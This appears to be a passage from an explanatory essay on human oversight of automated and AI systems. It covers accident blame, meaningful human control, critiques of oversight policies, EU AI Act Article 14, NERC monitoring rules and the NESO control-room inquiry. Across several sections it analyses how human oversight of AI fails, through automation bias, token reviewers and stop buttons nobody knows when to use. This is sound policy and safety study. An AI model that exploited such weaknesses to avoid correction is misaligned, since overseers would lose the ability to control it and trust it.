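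The driver could brake and had a clear duty to watch the road. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, watching a mostly reliable machine for hours, and she had no say over the software or the staffing. To divide the blame fairly, investigators can ask what a competent person in the same seat could have seen, done and achieved. The DC-10 crew who landed too fast in New York could have read their airspeed and taken over the throttles. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the correct motor but then could not turn the trim wheel.

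Elish's cases are prominent accidents, so they do not show how often operators take the blame unfairly. Organizations sometimes face penalties too. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge over the 737 MAX.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say when people are in control of an autonomous system in a way that justifies holding them responsible. Their 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, sets two conditions:

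- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what it can do and recognizes that others may hold them responsible for it.

MCAS failed the first condition on the Lion Air flight because it kept pushing the nose down when everyone involved had reason to keep it up. Nobody could trace its actions to the pilots, because they did not know it existed. Boeing's engineers understood the software, but the second condition also requires someone to have understood its likely effects when an ordinary crew was flying.

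Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system continuously. The tank's float switch could meet both if it reliably closed the inlet when the water was too high, and if an engineer understood the switch and was accountable for its behavior. The account is therefore useful for systems that act faster than people can.

The conditions are harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. Cutting 500 megawatts of supply to customers around Cleveland might have protected the wider region, but those customers had good reasons to want power. The conditions also do not specify how reliably a system must respond to the right reasons, so a regulator would still need to set a threshold.

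### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made entirely by machine, some required that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, and some required that human involvement be meaningful. Green argued that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He also argued that the policies legitimize flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. That official is also easy to blame if something goes wrong.

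In 2017, Durham Constabulary, a British police force, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but they often followed the rating, according to the EDPS. This shows why an official's signature is weak evidence of independent judgment. Frequent agreement alone does not show that the officers were wrong, since a good tool would also produce it.

Whether an oversight rule does net harm depends partly on how much extra automation it encourages. If reviewers catch 14 percent of an algorithm's harmful decisions, about the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands, the benefit disappears once the rule leads an agency to use the algorithm about 16 percent more (1/(1 − 0.14) ≈ 1.16). If reviewers caught 80 percent, use would have to grow fivefold. Green's survey of policies and experiments supports the claim that reviewers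 often perform poorly, but it does not measure how much additional use the rules cause.

There are good reasons to keep such rules. A legal right to refuse an automated recommendation helps an operator resist a manager who wants faster approvals. A duty to provide a stop button forces the manufacturer to build one. People sometimes rescue a system in ways its designers did not foresee, as the crew on the flight before the Lion Air crash did. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price add that a person may serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as slowing a process down or treating someone with dignity. A benefit claimant may reasonably want to explain her case to a person even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

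Green's proposal still allows human involvement. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and to submit both to public review before they adopt the system. This answers much of his objection, since an agency could no longer justify an algorithm by pointing to an untested reviewer. The process would take time and money, which may be hard to justify for minor decisions.

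### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain uses in recruitment, policing and education, and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI that forecast demand for the treatment works might count as a safety component, depending on whether its failure could endanger people.

The duties for most of these uses were to apply from August 2, 2026, but six days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties will now apply from December 2, 2027, for the uses just listed, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

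Each part of Article 14 can be compared with the evidence about how people supervise machines:

| Clause | What it requires | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | The provider designs the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively during use | Displays can help, but nuclear operators noticed fewer plant problems when separate displays showed extensive automation |
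| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | People are a poor last barrier against very fast or very rare failures |
| 14(3) | Measures match the risk, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in, specifies them for the user organization, or both | Effects do vary with the task, but instructions are weaker than built-in barriers, as at the Shell plant in Monaca |
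| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor it for anomalies | Learned behavior is hard to understand, and people check less when other work competes for their attention |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice | Awareness alone is a weak protection |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Explanations often improve judgments, but airline pilots checked a more transparent planner less |
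| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | This requires time, skill and practical authority as well as permission |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | This works if a safe state exists and somebody knows when to stop |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | The second check adds most when the two people make different mistakes |

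The clause on automation bias is the least convincing safeguard. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh warned their participants that the automatic routine was imperfect, and many still missed its failures. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell at every level of experience. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 45 percent.

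A stop button gives operators a way to act, but it helps only if they can see that something is wrong. FirstEnergy's operators could not have responded to lost lines they did not know about, however good their switches were. Some systems also cannot be safely stopped without something to take over. An aircraft in flight needs someone or something to keep flying it, and an AI that balances a power grid would need an immediate replacement.

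The two-person rule for biometric identification has a clearer logic. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches. If the two judge independently, both will confirm 4 percent. If the second reviewer simply copies the first in half of cases, the figure rises to 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12 percent. The clause's requirement that they check matches "separately" is therefore very important. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where a second check is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these areas can deprive a person of their liberty.

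Article 14 mainly requires AI providers to make oversight possible. Article 26 requires the organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and Article 14 requires providers to enable oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate". Manheim and Homewood object that lawmakers claimed without evidence that oversight is effective and left standards bodies to define what that means. A broad law may have to leave such details to standards, since one error rate would probably not suit both an exam-scoring system and a gas network. But unless the standards require a test with real overseers and planted errors, a provider could satisfy each clause by supplying a manual and a stop button.

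### What would make oversight effective?

The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's involvement improves decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Its paper offers no legal interpretation, but it identifies assumptions that often make oversight fail. Each suggests a condition that an organization would have to meet:

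| Mistaken assumption | What the organization needs instead |
|---|---|
| The system will work only in the conditions its designers expected | Safeguards that keep it within those conditions, and time for an operator to react |
| The system will hand over difficult cases | An explicit mechanism that recognizes such cases, alerts a person and transfers control |
| Automated advice does not influence people | Reasons and confidence scores with each result, and an interface that encourages critical thinking |
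| A decision is not automated if a person makes the final choice | Full oversight wherever operators rely heavily on recommendations |
| Operators have the authority to disagree | Freedom to override the system without fear of the consequences, and enough expertise to do so |
| People and machines naturally make up for each other's weaknesses | Clear roles, deliberate design and training |

Even with a clear display and a stop button, an operator may be afraid to intervene. An operator who overrides a correct recommendation may have to explain the mistake, while one who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the system. If managers punish only the first kind of error, a cautious operator will approve nearly everything. An organization could check for this by comparing how it treated staff after each kind of mistake.

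Confidence scores are a more doubtful remedy. The EDPS says that automated systems often cannot assess their own limits, so an AI may report high confidence in the unusual cases where a person most needs a warning. To check the scores, an organization would have to compare past ones with actual results, and even then they might mislead when conditions changed.

Some of the examples are also less helpful than the general points. One EDPS example is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, applied to school grades in 2020, which gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it. The group did lack agency, but it was advising on a policy, not supervising a system in operation. The EDPS also attributes the 737 MAX crashes partly to overreliance on automation. That describes Boeing's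 assumptions better than the conduct of the Lion Air pilots, who did not know that MCAS existed.

The EDPS takes its definition of oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The paper proposes that overseers need four things: the power to affect the system and its results, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The first two cover agency, control and visibility. The last two concern the overseer, who may be exhausted or may earn a bonus for quick approvals, so oversight can be ineffective even when a company provides a perfect display and a working stop button.

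### What grid operators in North America must monitor

Rules for the North American grid are much more specific. After the 2003 blackout, a 2005 US law created mandatory reliability standards, and the first took effect in 2007. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops and enforces them under US federal supervision, while Canadian provinces have their own arrangements. The US law set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and regulators have since raised that maximum for inflation.

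Several standards deal directly with what control rooms must be able to see. They apply to transmission operators, which run the high-voltage lines, and to reliability coordinators such as MISO:

| Question | Requirement | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who must see what? | Transmission operators monitor their own area and relevant equipment outside it. Coordinators monitor their own area and neighboring ones | TOP-001, IRO-002 |
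| How often must they assess the grid? | At least once every 30 minutes, covering its present state and what would happen after a further failure | TOP-001, IRO-008 |
| What if the alarm software fails? | A separate monitor notifies the operators | TOP-010, IRO-018 |
| What if other monitoring tools fail? | A transmission operator notifies its coordinator and affected neighbors of any unplanned outage of 30 minutes or more | TOP-001 |
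| What if a control center stops working? | A backup takes over fully within two hours | EOP-008 |
| Who can order action? | Coordinators and transmission operators can give instructions that others must follow, unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements | IRO-001, TOP-001 |

The alarm requirement addresses one of the main failures in Ohio. A working monitor would have given FirstEnergy's operators about 50 minutes to start checking their displays by hand before the first main line tripped, and a reason to believe callers who reported trouble on their grid.

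The 30-minute limit leaves a larger gap. If FirstEnergy had completed an assessment at 15:05, just before the first line tripped, the next would have been due at 15:35. By then the second line had tripped, and the third tripped six minutes later. Because the assessment covers the next possible failure, a grid that passes it should survive one loss. But after that loss, operators could spend most of half an hour without knowing that another would be dangerous.

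An assessment can also be on time but wrong if its model is out of date, as MISO's was. TOP-010 and IRO-018 therefore require procedures for checking the quality of the data and the analysis, and for showing that quality to operators. An operator who sees that the last assessment was unreliable can at least operate the grid more cautiously.

These requirements are easier to audit than those in Article 14. An inspector can check whether a company completed 48 assessments in a day, but would struggle to decide whether someone had "duly monitored" an AI system. The count does not show that anyone understood the assessments, and FirstEnergy's operators had mostly accurate measurements they did not use. Still, a missed assessment is a clear breach that a regulator can act on before an accident.

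Grid regulators can be this precise because engineers have defined a permitted state. Voltages and line loads must stay within limits, and the system must survive the loss of any one element. For many AI systems, nobody has defined acceptable behavior as exactly. A regulator that copied the 30-minute interval without such a definition would require frequent checks with no agreed criteria for failing them. For narrower uses, such as controlling the level in a tank, the definition already exists and similar rules would be practical.

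### What could managers see of Britain's control room?

Senior managers also depend on signals, usually reports from the people who run the system. In 2026 an investigation into the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the publicly owned body that runs Great Britain's electricity system, raised doubts about how well those signals worked.

A heatwave strained Britain's grid from June 22 to 26. The grid runs at about 50 hertz, and its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. On the evening of June 23, frequency stayed below NESO's normal lower bound of 49.8 hertz for extended periods but remained within statutory limits, according to EconoTimes' *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026). In *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*, NESO's director of system operations, Dyke, said that no customers had lost power,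 voltage had stayed within limits and no lines had been overloaded.

Whistleblowers gave a more alarming account to Claire Coutinho, then the opposition's energy spokesperson, alleging that control-room staff had been encouraged to conceal or alter records of their efforts to stabilize the grid. *NESO letter conditions during hot weather* (2026), published by Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, lists a further claim that, to protect NESO's reputation, Corporate Affairs staff had urged operators not to take certain stabilizing actions. The use of "live documents" had allegedly kept these interventions off the public record.

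NESO hired the law firm Eversheds Sutherland to investigate, and the regulator committed to overseeing the work, according to Ofgem's *Review and investigation of energy system operation during extreme heat*. NESO's published terms of reference included interviews with control-room staff who had worked that week. The firm interviewed 36 witnesses and reported on October 19.

It did not substantiate the allegations. LBC's *Staff at Britain’s grid operator did not cover up blackout risks* quotes its finding that no witness reported an instruction to delete, alter or suppress records. The firm also found no written evidence of improper changes to documents, and all witnesses denied that Corporate Affairs had directly interfered in control-room decisions. A lack of written evidence is weak evidence against a claim that people avoided making records, so the interviews matter more. The interviews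 are substantial evidence against an explicit instruction, although employees may be reluctant to describe one to a firm their employer hired.

The investigators did find cultural, governance and control problems. Multiple witnesses said that senior managers did not fully understand how the control room worked or the pressures on its staff. The firm also found high levels of stress and concern in the control room. *Neso boss Fintan Slye resigns as government backs fresh leadership* (Young, 2026) quotes the firm's description of a "significant disconnect" between control-room staff and NESO's leadership. According to UA.News' *Investigation finds cultural and control problems at Britain’s Neso*, which summarizes a Guardian article, employees felt that their complaints got too little attention because NESO needed to maintain relations with the government and regulators.

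These are the witnesses' perceptions, and "multiple" could mean a few people or many. But if they are right, NESO's leaders had a visibility problem that new control-room screens would not fix. When an operator reports that a shift was close to its limits, a manager who does not know what a normal shift involves may take the report for a routine complaint. If the board then sees only that no customers lost power, it will learn little about how much effort or luck that took. Eversheds recommended changes to how employees raise concerns and how NESO responds, and NESO accepted all the recommendations.

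The chief executive, Fintan Slye, resigned on December 3. LBC's *Boss of Britain’s grid operator quits after power supply warnings* quotes the board as saying that fresh leadership was in NESO's best interests, and Slye as saying that it was the right time to step down after establishing NESO under public ownership. Neither quoted statement gives the investigation as the reason.

Ofgem still has to decide whether the grid met its security standards, which Eversheds was not asked to determine, and whether staff followed the required procedures. EconoTimes reports that NESO's technical review is due by December 11, 2026, and that Ofgem aims to publish its conclusions on grid security by January 31, 2027. Ofgem is also examining whether workplace culture or worries about reputation affected decisions, which could have happened without anyone giving an improper instruction. Those findings are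 due by March 31, 2027, according to UA.News.

Ofgem's *Regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system* also examines whether the control room's records are sufficient to establish what happened, what people decided and why, and whether anyone broke the rules. If the records are insufficient, Ofgem may be unable to tell whether the operators kept the grid secure that week or were lucky that nothing else failed.
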